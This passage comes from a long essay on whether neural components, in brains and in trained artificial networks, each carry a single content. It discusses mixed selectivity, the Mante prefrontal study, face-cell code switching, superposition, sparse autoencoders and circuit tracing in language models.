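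For the main experiment, the researchers used a hologram to direct light onto about 18 IC-encoders at once while the mouse saw no picture. They looked only at other cells, more than 50 micrometres away, that the light hadn't activated directly. The model identified the activity of these cells as the picture with the matching bar on about 40% of trials. Chance was 25%, and the same kind of model was right on 48% of trials when the mouse saw the pictures. Stimulating a similar number of segment responders had no such effect on the other cells. Stimulating cells that preferred a picture without an illusory bar was much less effective at recreating that picture's pattern, so it wasn't enough for the stimulated cells to prefer a certain arrangement of shapes.

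No one has run a comparable experiment for any of the cases from brightness to colour, so this is the best evidence here that a small group of cells both carries a filled-in content and affects other cells accordingly. But the model could only match the activity to one of four pictures, so the result shows that the activity resembled the response to a whole picture, not that it represented a bar and nothing else. The experiment also measured brain activity, not what the mice saw. If mice trained to report a bar's angle did not report one during stimulation, we would have to conclude that the recreated pattern isn't enough for seeing a contour.

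The result also makes it harder to say where the component for the contour ends. If IC-encoders cause other V1 cells to adopt the contour's pattern, those cells carry information about the contour too. Shin and colleagues describe a loop in which segment responders send signals to later areas, those areas send signals about the contour back to IC-encoders, and IC-encoders reinforce the pattern within V1. We can treat the IC-encoders as the component and the other cells' activity as its effect, or we can count the whole pattern as the component. The experiment favours the first option, because it shows that the two groups of cells have different effects within V1.

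The evidence for the rest of the loop is weaker. In a further experiment on two mice, the researchers stimulated the same kinds of V1 cell and looked at activity in later visual areas. They concluded that segment responders, but not IC-encoders, recreated the pattern for the contour there. But the model's median success rates were nearly equal, at 27.8% for segment responders and 27.5% for IC-encoders. Only the rate for segment responders was significantly above chance, but the researchers had tested 22 groups of those cells and only 11 groups of IC-encoders. The two kinds of cell may well have the same effect on later areas.

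## Cells that carry several contents, or change them

The mouse cells that respond to illusory contours are a good candidate for a component with a single content, partly because the experimenters selected them for responding to one picture and not to others. Most cells in the front of the brain are harder to match to a single content. The same cell may fire more when an animal sees green, when it sees something move to the right, and when it is about to look left. If components are cells, such a cell violates the separateness condition, under which no component serves two contents.

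### Mixed selectivity

Physiologists say that a cell has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several task variables in combination. Suppose a monkey sees dots that are either red or green and move either left or right, and four of its cells fire at these rates, in spikes per second:

| | Red, left | Green, left | Red, right | Green, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour cell | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
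| Motion cell | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Linear mixed cell | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Nonlinear mixed cell | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

In the linear mixed cell, green adds 10 spikes whichever way the dots move, and rightward motion adds 20 whatever their colour. In the nonlinear mixed cell, colour affects the spike count only if the dots move right.

Linear mixing poses little problem for the one-to-one claim if directions in activity space can be components. A second linear cell might add 20 for green and 10 for rightward motion, so that its rates are 10, 30, 20 and 40. Twice its rate minus the first cell's is then 10 for red dots and 40 for green dots, however they move. As in the sum-and-difference network, this combination defines a direction that carries colour, although neither cell does so by itself.

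Nonlinear mixing allows distinctions that linear mixing doesn't. Suppose the monkey should press a lever for green dots moving left and for red dots moving right, but not for the other two combinations. A later cell that only adds up weighted signals can't learn this from the first three cells in the table. The colour cell's responses to the two "press" stimuli total 30 + 10 = 40, and its responses to the other two total 10 + 30 = 40. The totals are also equal for the motion cell and the linear mixed cell. No weighted sum of these cells can therefore be above a threshold for both "press" stimuli and below it for both of the others. The later cell can learn the task if it also receives signals from the nonlinear cell, because the colour cell plus the motion cell minus twice the nonlinear cell gives 20 for the "press" stimuli and 0 for the others.

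Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues looked for this benefit in 2013, using recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. On some trials the monkeys then judged whether a second sequence was the same, and on others they picked out the two pictures from a larger set. The pictures, orders and tasks made 24 conditions. The researchers estimated how many two-group divisions of these conditions a weighted sum of the cells' responses could produce, and the number was close to the highest possible. It fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the picking task, although the researchers could still decode which pictures the monkeys had seen. The fall came from the nonlinear part of the cells' responses. This suggests that the monkeys needed the mixing to do the task, though nobody removed it to test this.

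One can fairly say that the nonlinear cell in the table has a single content, "green and moving right". But a psychologist's task analysis would normally have one box for colour and another for motion, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. Real cells also tend to respond by different amounts to many combinations, so they don't each match a single combination.

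It isn't clear how common nonlinear mixing is. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* treats it as the normal form of mixed selectivity and linear mixing as marginal. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas it compares, though more in the prefrontal one.

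### Motion, colour and choice in one population

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) examines how an animal can use one variable and ignore another if most cells are mixed. Two monkeys were trained to watch a patch of coloured moving dots and report either the main direction of motion or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. A cue indicated which to report, so the same dots could require opposite responses in the two contexts.

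The researchers recorded 388 single cells and 1,014 signals that each came from several cells, in and around a prefrontal region that helps control eye movements. They used principal components analysis to keep the 12 directions in activity space that accounted for the most variation in these units' average activity. They then estimated how much each unit's firing depended on the motion, the colour, the context and the monkey's choice. For each of these four variables, the units' dependences together define a direction in activity space. Finally, the researchers adjusted the four directions to be at right angles to one another.

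While a monkey was deciding, the population's activity moved steadily along the choice direction, one way for one target and the opposite way for the other. Motion and colour each moved it sideways along a separate direction, and stronger signals moved it farther. These sideways movements had mostly died away by the time the dots disappeared, but the choice signal remained. The directions were nearly the same in both contexts.

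In the recordings, strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore pushed population activity farther along the direction that encodes motion than moderate motion it was supposed to use, yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice. This doesn't fit the common view that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex.

The analysis set the four directions at right angles, so the angles aren't evidence that the directions are separate. The evidence is that the patterns for motion and choice were already very different before this adjustment. In one of the two monkeys, however, the pattern for colour closely resembled the pattern for choice, so Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject the filtering view of colour for that animal.

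### What the trained network added

The researchers trained an artificial network on a similar task to find out how a population of neurons could use a signal in one context and ignore it in another. Every unit received motion, colour and context signals and was connected to the others. The training specified only the correct final answer, but the network's activity moved through its state space much as the monkeys' neural activity did. The researchers could examine the network in far more detail than the monkeys' brains.

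When the motion and colour inputs were off, the network could rest at any of a series of states that lay roughly along a line, called a line attractor, with one choice at each end. If an input pushed the network off the line, the network soon settled back onto it, at a point that depended on the context and was not always the one it had left.

We can see how this works by reducing the network to two numbers: x, the position along the line, and y, a disturbance that dies away. In the motion context, the disturbance adds its own size to x as it dies, and in the colour context it subtracts its own size. Let a pulse of motion change (x, y) by (1, 1) and a pulse of colour change it by (1, −1). The final changes in x are

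motion context: motion 1 + 1 = 2, colour 1 − 1 = 0

colour context: motion 1 − 1 = 0, colour 1 + 1 = 2.

Both pulses arrive at full strength in both contexts, and both at first move the network the same distance along the line. The network then settles, which doubles the effect of the relevant pulse and cancels that of the irrelevant one. Mante and colleagues summarise this with a "selection vector", which in the example is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. An input affects the decision only to the extent that it points along this vector.

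The network shows that a single population can select the relevant signal without a filter or a separate group of cells for each variable, but not that monkeys do it this way. In the network, the motion and colour signals lasted as long as the input, whereas in the monkeys they faded earlier. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) later fitted simpler models to the recordings and found two mechanisms that fitted equally well. In one, the interactions within the prefrontal cortex change with the context. In the other, subtle changes in the inputs select the relevant signal. These mechanisms differ in their causal relations, so even a good description of where each variable lies in the activity space doesn't settle the causal match.

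Assigning each variable a single direction may also be a simplification. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found that context, decisions and sensory information each involve several dimensions, and that the activity first moves in a straight line and later rotates.

### Burnston's argument against separate parts

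Burnston argues that the Mante study shows algorithmic homuncularism, the view that each content in an algorithm has its own part, to be false of the prefrontal cortex. Individual cells respond to several variables, so no cell or group of cells has a single content, such as motion. The researchers could separate the variables only by describing the whole population. Burnston concludes that any division into parts would be arbitrary. Shea posits one vehicle for the input, varying in motion and colour, and another for the context. Burnston asks why there aren't two input vehicles, or a single vehicle that varies in motion, colour and context, and sees nothing in the data that could settle the choice.

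Burnston also argues that we can't separate the vehicles in time. If the algorithm has stages, there should be a moment when the brain has the input content but not yet the choice. But every state of the population has a position on each of the four axes, so all four contents are present throughout.

Two experiments on the orbitofrontal cortex count against Padoa-Schioppa and Conen's model of economic choice, in which separate cells represent the value of the chosen option. In one, from 2015, Laurence Hunt and colleagues recorded single cells and the slow electrical waves around them while monkeys weighed rewards against costs. One component of the waves reflected how quickly activity built up on a trial, and activity built up faster when the rewards were high. Once the researchers took this component into account, the value of the chosen option explained nothing more about the cells' firing,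 though the values of the individual options still explained some of it. The signal for chosen value may therefore be a side effect of how fast the whole population reaches a decision.

In 2016 Erin Rich and Jonathan Wallis found that a population of cells in this area switched back and forth between representing the values of two pictures while a monkey was choosing between them. It switched more often when the values were close and when the monkey took longer. The same cells seem to alternate between the two contents until the monkey chooses.

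Burnston's argument is convincing about cells, but the method of analysis supports it less than Burnston suggests. Suppose a population consisted of a hundred pure colour cells and a hundred pure motion cells. The same analysis would still derive every axis from the whole data set, and half the numbers in each axis would be zero. The evidence against separate parts is the mixing in individual cells. Mante and colleagues did find some units that only one variable affected, but these were part of a continuous range of mixtures and didn't form a distinct group.

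The argument about time is weaker. A population can have a position on the choice axis before any decision, so the relevant times are when that position begins to vary with the choice and when it stops varying with the motion. In the recordings, the motion signal faded while the choice signal persisted. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports clearer stages in another prefrontal experiment, in which monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same before they could prepare a movement. The population first carried detailed information about the numbers and their order, then an abstract "same" or "different" signal that didn't depend on which numbers they were. Some cells responded only to number or only to the decision, but many had mixed responses.

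A defender of separate parts could also treat the whole prefrontal population as one component, which receives information about motion from one area and about colour from another. Burnston replies that cells in sensory areas and below the cortex often carry mixed contents too. Treating larger populations as the parts would also leave the most interesting step, selecting the relevant input, without the kind of explanation homuncularists want.

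### Directions as components

If directions count as components, the Mante study seems to support the one-to-one claim more than it undermines it, because motion, colour, context and choice each have their own direction, at least in one monkey. Burnston could accept this, because Burnston's notion of a vehicle allows several vehicles to share the same cells. The disagreement is then about whether such vehicles count as parts.

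One reason to call something a part is that we can change it without changing the others. This is easy in the artificial network, where researchers can set the state to any point. In an animal, it means changing many cells by particular amounts. The prefrontal population has thousands of linear mixed cells like the two in the earlier example. To make the activity of those two represent green instead of red without changing the motion it represents, an experimenter would have to raise the first by exactly 10 spikes a second and the second by exactly 20. Raising only the first would change both contents.

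Amit Vinograd, David Anderson and colleagues came close to the required experiment in 2024, in the hypothalamus of mice. When a male mouse watches other mice fight, activity there moves along an approximate line attractor, which seems to track how aggressive the animal's internal state is. The researchers used light to activate a few chosen cells. Activating cells that contributed mainly to the line moved the population's activity along it, and the activity stayed at its new position, whereas activating cells that contributed mainly to another dimension pushed the activity off the line, and it quickly returned. The two directions therefore have different causal roles. But the method worked because different cells contributed most to each direction, which is not the case in a thoroughly mixed population.

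There is also evidence that some directions are easier for an animal to use than others. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys move a cursor on a screen with the activity of their motor cortex, then changed how patterns of activity moved the cursor. Within hours the monkeys could learn a new rule that used the ways their cells already tended to vary together, but they had much more trouble with one that required new combinations. So some directions that we can define in a population's activity are hard for the brain to control, and a defender of directions can use this to rule out arbitrary ones.

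### A function for each context

Burnston has also argued, in *Getting over Atomism* (2019), that mixed cells don't rule out dividing the brain into parts. He distinguishes two views of what such a division requires. According to atomism, we must be able to say what each part does with little reference to the rest of the system, and then explain the whole by putting these functions together. According to contextualism, a part may do different things in different contexts. We can still divide the system if we can say what each part does within a given context, and if parts differ in how their functions change between contexts.

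The main example is area MT, which Salzman and colleagues stimulated to bias monkeys' judgements of motion. About 94% of its cells also respond to depth. Their responses predict monkeys' judgements of depth, and stimulating the area can change those judgements. Cells that prefer similar depths lie near each other in a map that cuts across the map for motion, so the area can't be split into a motion part and a depth part. Burnston (2015), in *Perceptual Context and the Nature of Neural Function*, concludes that calling MT the brain's motion detector is a mistake and that there is no better single label.

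This allows a modest version of the one-to-one claim, in which each content has its own component within a given context. It resembles Hacohen's proposal that a component has a content relative to an explanation. But fixing the context doesn't always give each content its own component. In the Mante experiment, the population carried the colour of the dots as well as their motion, even when the monkey had to judge only motion. An MT cell likewise carries both direction and depth when the animal sees an object that has both.

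The philosopher Michael Silberstein objects that if functions can change with context in this way, "mechanism" no longer means anything distinctive. Burnston, in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, answers that a mechanistic explanation is still possible if we can find a further mechanism that detects the context and reorganises the parts. The context signal in the trained network is a simple example: it changes which inputs the network selects, and the researchers could work out how. Nobody has yet identified this further mechanism in the prefrontal cortex itself, since the two models fit equally well.

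### Finding the same vehicle twice

We can tell whether a component has changed its content only if we can recognise the component on another occasion. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace argues that neuroscientists have no principled way of doing this. Mace thinks that philosophers who hold that vehicles are real, such as Shea, Egan and Burnston, have to appeal to robustness to show it. But two patterns of activity are the same vehicle only if they are alike in the respects that matter, and we often don't know which respects those are. If the vehicle is a train of spikes, the exact timing might matter, or only the number of spikes. If it is a group of cells, it might have to contain the same cells, or just cells with the same connections.

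Mace says that in practice researchers ignore some detail. They smooth spike trains, average over trials and animals, and count two patterns as the same if they occur in roughly the same place and seem to do the same job. This is a sensible way to do neuroscience, but it might group together patterns the brain treats differently, or remove a detail the brain relies on.

In the Mante study, the researchers recorded most of the units in different sessions and combined them afterwards, so the states of the "population" are averages that no one observed in either monkey's brain. The two monkeys had different cells, and the researchers matched the choice directions across them because both varied with choice. If we identify vehicles by their contents like this, we can't then discover that the same vehicle has the same content in both animals.

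Cells can also change over longer periods. In 2017 Laura Driscoll, Christopher Harvey and colleagues tracked cells in the parietal cortex of mice running through a virtual maze. Over several weeks, many cells gained, lost or changed their relation to the task, although the mice still performed it well. A pairing of cells with contents that was right in the first week could therefore be wrong a month later, even if the task analysis stayed the same.

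Mace's argument doesn't show that vehicles are unreal. If researchers could find which differences between patterns affect later stages, they would have a criterion that didn't depend on the labels they began with. Mace replies that present methods of intervention are too coarse to show this. That is true of most experiments on monkeys, but less true of experiments like Vinograd's.

### Face cells that switch

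A cell's content may change much faster than this. In 1999 Yasuko Sugase and colleagues reported that single cells in the monkey temporal cortex first distinguish faces from other things, then carry finer information, such as identity or expression, about 50 milliseconds later. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that cells' preferences change together across the population, rather than staying the same while more detail arrives.

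Face cells in macaques at first use a general code that applies to all objects and is well suited to detecting a face. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the population switches to a code specific to faces. Cells reverse their preferences along the main dimensions used to detect a face and become sensitive to many more dimensions that help tell one face from another. The switch doesn't happen when the monkey sees other objects.

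Suppose a cell's firing rate is 20 + 5x at first and 20 − 5x later, where x is how face-like an image is on some scale. A rate of 25 means x = 1 before the switch and x = −1 after it. A later stage that decoded the rate the same way throughout would get the sign of x wrong either before the switch or after it.

*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect involving memory. In two face areas, the directions that describe cells' responses to familiar faces rotate away from those for unfamiliar faces, but only late in the response. The same cells can therefore carry what a face looks like and, slightly later, information that depends on having seen it before.

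A defender of one-to-one pairing could treat a cell during a certain period as the component, so that the early and late responses are two components with one content each. Algorithmic homuncularism allows this, because its parts may be distinct in time. But then something in the brain has to keep the periods apart, and anyone who relies on this division has to identify what does so. The division is real if downstream cells respond differently to the early and late signals, but not if they simply add up everything they receive.

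The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) points out that artificial networks used as models of vision have stable tuning and so may not fully capture how primates see. No one yet knows how the switch affects what a monkey sees. According to Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, the researchers plan to study this in animals that report their perceptions.

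### Cells that match single variables

Other work suggests that cells seem mixed partly because we describe them with the wrong variables. The sum unit in the sum-and-difference network is mixed if we describe the lights by their two intensities, but not if we describe them by their total. Similarly, each face cell that seems to mix several of Chang and Tsao's 50 dimensions might match a single variable of another kind.

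Irina Higgins and colleagues, including Chang and Tsao, tested this in 2021. They trained an artificial network called a β-VAE on pictures of faces. It compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β × (cost of the information in the latent variables),

where a larger β puts more pressure on the network to use few variables that vary independently. Nobody tells the network what they should stand for. Researchers find out by changing one variable and looking at how the rebuilt face changes, and some turn out to correspond roughly to things like age, gender or the direction the face is turned.

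The researchers compared these variables with the average responses of 159 cells in a macaque face area to 2,100 faces. Many cells matched a single variable, and did so better than they matched the variables of other models, including the one with 50 dimensions. Versions of the network that separated the variables more cleanly also matched the cells better. The researchers could use the responses of a small number of cells to set the matching variables and produce recognisable pictures of faces the monkeys had seen.

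This is some of the best evidence for pairing single cells with single contents, but it has limits. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can recover the true independent variables from data without further assumptions, so the β-VAE's list depends on its design and on the pictures it learned from. The match is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that later stages read the cells the way the network reads its variables. And if face cells switch codes within a response, averaging over the response may blend the two codes. Repeating the comparison in short time windows would show whether the cells match the same variables before and after the switch.

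There is also evidence that cells in the frontal cortex carry one content each. In 2019 Junya Hirokawa, Adam Kepecs and colleagues recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats that made decisions based on both smells and expected rewards. A clustering method that was not based on any theory of choice sorted the cells into groups, and each group's responses corresponded to one variable in a model of the rats' decisions, such as confidence. Cells that send signals to the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, mostly carried a single variable, which suggests that the striatum receives one content separately from the rest. By contrast, David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland looked for groups in the parietal cortex of rats in 2014 and found that cells combined the variables as if at random.

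If every cell mixes variables in random proportions, some will respond almost entirely to one variable by chance. Such pure cells are evidence that the brain has separate groups only if there are more of them than random mixing would produce.

### Are the cells' own axes special?

If only directions matter, it shouldn't make any difference which cells carry the activity. In 2024 Meenakshi Khosla, Alex Williams, Josh McDermott and Nancy Kanwisher tested whether this is true of brains.

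Their idea was to compare individual units across brains. If two copies of the intensity network see the same pairs of lights, with the two intensities varying independently and by equal amounts, the left unit in one correlates perfectly with the left unit in the other. If the sum-and-difference network replaces the second copy, the left unit's correlation is only about 0.71 with the sum unit and no higher with the difference unit. If evolution and learning set the axes at random, real brains would match each other no better than brains whose activity the researchers had mathematically rotated.

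They matched better in both vision and hearing, as did artificial networks trained on natural images or sounds. The networks' axes also partly aligned with those of the brains. Khosla and colleagues suggest that certain axes can reduce wiring, because later stages need fewer connections to read the information they use.

The human data came from fMRI, which pools the activity of many cells. The axes of these pooled measurements could match across people because similar cells lie close together, even if each cell carries a somewhat mixed set of contents. The results also don't show that the favoured axes are ones a psychologist would include in a task analysis. They do count against the idea that brains divide information among cells arbitrarily, and against relying only on distances between patterns, since those distances stay the same when the axes are rotated.

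To show that cells pair one-to-one with contents, researchers would have to fix the list of contents before looking at the recordings, then find groups of cells that match it better than random mixtures do. The same groups would have to appear in other animals and other tasks, and changing one group would have to alter the use of its content while leaving the others intact. Those who think the population is the vehicle would have to show that it doesn't matter which cells carry a change. For example, in a population of two cells where later stages read the direction (0.6, 0.8), raising the first cell by 5 or the second by 3.75 moves the activity by 3 along that direction. The two interventions should affect the animal's judgement equally if the direction is the vehicle, but their effects should differ according to which cell was changed if the cells have contents of their own.

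## Assigning contents to the parts of trained networks

Researchers can read the activation of every unit in a trained artificial network, set any unit to a new value, and rerun the same input as often as they like. Nobody can do this with a brain. So if each represented content has its own part in any neural system, this should be easiest to show in an artificial network.

### Curvature from shading

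Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a small network to work out a surface's curvature from its shading. The network had 122 input units that imitated on-centre and off-centre cells, 27 hidden units and 24 output units. The outputs indicated how sharply the surface curved and in which direction. The side of a drinks can, for example, curves sharply around the can but not along its length.

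After the network was trained on images of smoothly shaded surfaces, many of its hidden units had receptive fields like those of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, with long strips where light excited the unit beside strips where light inhibited it. The network used these units to find curvature. Some mainly helped the outputs indicate the direction of the curve, and others helped them distinguish bulges from hollows. But a physiologist who tested such a unit with bars and edges would probably have called it a bar or edge detector.

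Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that to know what a unit does, we need to know its projective field (which units it affects and how) as well as its receptive field. The sum unit in the sum-and-difference network is an extreme case, because it is tuned to total brightness but has no effect on the network's output.

The result shows that the tuning of simple cells in the brain fits the role of computing curvature as well as it fits finding zero-crossings, the role Marr and Hildreth proposed for them. It doesn't show that the cells compute curvature.

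### Sixteen propositions in four hidden units

The second early case concerns what a network has stored, not what it is currently processing. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a network to judge whether sixteen propositions were true, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs". Each proposition was a string of sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which gave a value near 1 for "true" and near 0 for "false". It also correctly judged two propositions that were not in its training set, "cats have legs" and "cats have scales".

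Ramsey and colleagues argued that no part of this network stores any one proposition. Each answer depends on many weights, which also affect the answers to many other propositions. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from the first network's, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues thought this mattered because we ordinarily take beliefs to be separate states with separate effects. If Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, he could use either fact to conclude that the butler is lying. We assume that he might have used only one of these beliefs, and that there is a fact about which one. Ramsey and colleagues held that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused an output in their network.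 They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

One objection to Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument is that each proposition does have its own vehicle, the pattern of activation it produces in the four hidden units. They replied that this pattern exists only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials when they aren't thinking about it. They admitted that a hidden but separate code for each proposition would seriously undermine their argument, and left it to their critics to find one.

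Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objected that a stored proposition can have effects without having a discrete part to itself. Similarly, geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle cell anaemia, even though the gene's chemical structure may be of no special interest to a biochemist. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel's *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994) gave a concrete counterexample, which Egan described as a simple network in which one can add or delete a single distributed representation.

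An even simpler network shows how this is possible. It has two input units and one output unit, and its output is the weighted sum of its inputs. The input for "dogs have fur" is (1, 1) and the input for "cats have fur" is (1, −1). With weights of 1 and 0, the output is 1 for both, so the network treats both as true. If we change the weights to 0.5 and 0.5, the output is still 1 for dogs but 0 for cats. Both weights changed, and both help to store both propositions, yet the network has lost only the proposition about cats. The output for dogs depends only on the sum of the weights, and the output for cats only on their difference, so either quantity can affect the output while the other does not.

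This works perfectly because the two inputs are at right angles. In Ramsey and colleagues' network, "dogs have fur" and "dogs have legs" share twelve of their sixteen digits, so a similar change to one would tend to affect the other. Their argument therefore fails as a general claim about distributed storage, though it may be right about their network.

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used much the same principle to edit single facts in language models, for example making a model complete sentences as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. But Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that locating a component that carries a fact doesn't guarantee that changing the component will change the fact as intended. They attribute this to incomplete explanations, which identify where something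 happens but not what the component does there.

### Curve detectors

More recent research has looked for contents in the activity of networks instead of their weights, starting with single units. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues studied a family of units in InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to classify photographs. Each unit responds to curves at a different orientation. Their paper *Curve Detectors* explains that curves made a good test case for sceptics because most researchers already accepted that such networks contain edge detectors, and curves are only slightly more complicated. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection.

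The units respond to curves in photographs and in drawings, and units in later layers use their outputs to detect circles, spirals and more complicated shapes. The curve units therefore have both the right receptive fields and the right projective fields.

*Curve Circuits* (2021) tried to explain how the network detects curves. Units in the early layers detect short lines, and later ones detect small pieces of curve. A curve detector receives excitation from units that detect pieces of its preferred curve and inhibition from units that detect pieces bending the other way. To check this account, the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand. When they showed both networks artificial curves of many sizes and orientations, the handmade units responded in roughly the same way as the trained ones.

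Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses this research to illustrate how mechanistic explanation applies to artificial networks. Researchers break the network into parts, find which part does what, and then build a network by hand from what they have learned. The last step makes the explanation much more convincing than a list of labels, because the handmade network would probably have revealed a serious mistake about what the parts do. The handmade and trained units agree approximately on artificial curves, but the trained units may still do other things when they process photographs.

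Many units in the same network don't match any one content. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues also found a unit that detects cars fairly cleanly, but the next layer spreads this information over several units that mostly detect dogs. Even the curve detectors had no unit for some orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that the network does have detectors for curves that seemed to be missing, as directions in activity space rather than single units.

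### More contents than units

One reason training can produce a unit that responds to both cat faces and cars may be that the network has more contents to represent than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in very small networks.

Suppose a layer has only two units but has to carry three contents, A, B and C. It can give them directions spaced evenly around a circle:

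A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

A later stage reads each content by measuring how far the activity extends along its direction and setting negative values to zero. If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0) and the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identify the right two contents but show each at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out, leaving no activity in the layer.

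This arrangement is called superposition, and the errors it causes are called interference. Superposition works well when contents are sparse, meaning each is usually absent. If each of the three contents is independently present in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 3 out of 10,000 inputs.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to encode five contents in two units and then recover them. When the contents were often present, the network represented only the two most important. When they were rare enough, it represented all five, in directions arranged like the points of a pentagon. Larger layers have much more room for distinct directions. In a layer with 1,000 units, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, where 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they are the same.

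*Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* notes that superposition implies units that respond to several things, but that such units are only suggestive evidence of superposition. For example, both units in the sum-and-difference network respond to both lights, even though the network has only two intensities to represent and two units to represent them with.

Superposition creates a problem for the one-to-one claim even if directions count as components. The causal match requires that we can change one component while the others stay fixed. In the example with three contents, increasing A by 1 reduces the readings for B and C by 0.5 each. Two units have only two activations to set, so we can't choose three readings independently. If B and C are absent, the reduction has no effect, because their readings were already zero and negative values count as zero. If B is present, adding A lowers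 B's reading. The components are therefore only approximately separate, and only while few contents are present.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores contents in superposition, researchers have to find the directions that represent them without knowing what each direction stands for. Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first. It breaks each activation vector into a sum of a few directions from a very long list.

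Let x be the activation vector of a layer. The autoencoder first calculates a list of numbers f, one for each direction:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

where Wₑ is a table of weights, bₑ is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then adds up the directions in those amounts to produce an approximation of x:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the directions. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

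‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second penalises the sum of the numbers in f, so training favours descriptions that use few directions. A larger λ means fewer directions and a worse approximation. Researchers usually also fix the length of each direction, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the numbers smaller.

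Researchers often call the entries of f "features", but they also use that word for what the entries represent, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think this confuses vehicles with contents. A clearer name for the entries is "latents", which can refer only to vehicles.

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained autoencoders on a one-layer language model. Many of the autoencoders' latents were easier to interpret than the model's units. The next year Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using autoencoders with up to about 34 million latents. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Others responded to errors in computer code or to excessive praise.

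There are too many latents to interpret by hand, so a language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. Researchers then test how well the description predicts the latent's activity on other passages. These descriptions depend only on what activates a latent, not on what the latent does to the model's output, as Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) note in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. Lehky and Sejnowski warned about this gap.

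Steering can provide some evidence of what a latent represents. Researchers set the latent to a high value and see how the output changes. When Anthropic researchers set a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its usual maximum and asked the model for the best way to get to a nearby shop, it recommended walking across the bridge.

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results using the publicly available model Llama 3.1 and public autoencoders for it. They could extract latents and steer with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the context and the strength of the steering. They also had trouble distinguishing latents with similar themes. Claude and its autoencoders are not public, so some of these problems might come from the particular model or autoencoders they used. But if the method works only for well-chosen latents and settings, a successful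 demonstration is weak evidence about the latents nobody has tested.

### From Dallas to Austin

A content-isomorphic explanation needs the causal relations between latents as well as a list of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace those relations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

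The task of naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas can naturally be analyzed into two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. But the model might have learned to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" without representing Texas, and its output would be the same.

To find out, the researchers used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a layer's activity, while a transcoder predicts the output of part of a network from its input. Both use a long list of latents, few of which are active at once. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe how researchers use transcoders to replace blocks of the model that are especially hard to interpret. In Anthropic's version, a latent can affect all the later layers directly.

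For a single prompt, the researchers also held fixed the model's attention, the process that determines which earlier words affect which later ones. The direct effect of one latent on another is then simply

effect = activation of the first latent × strength of the connection.

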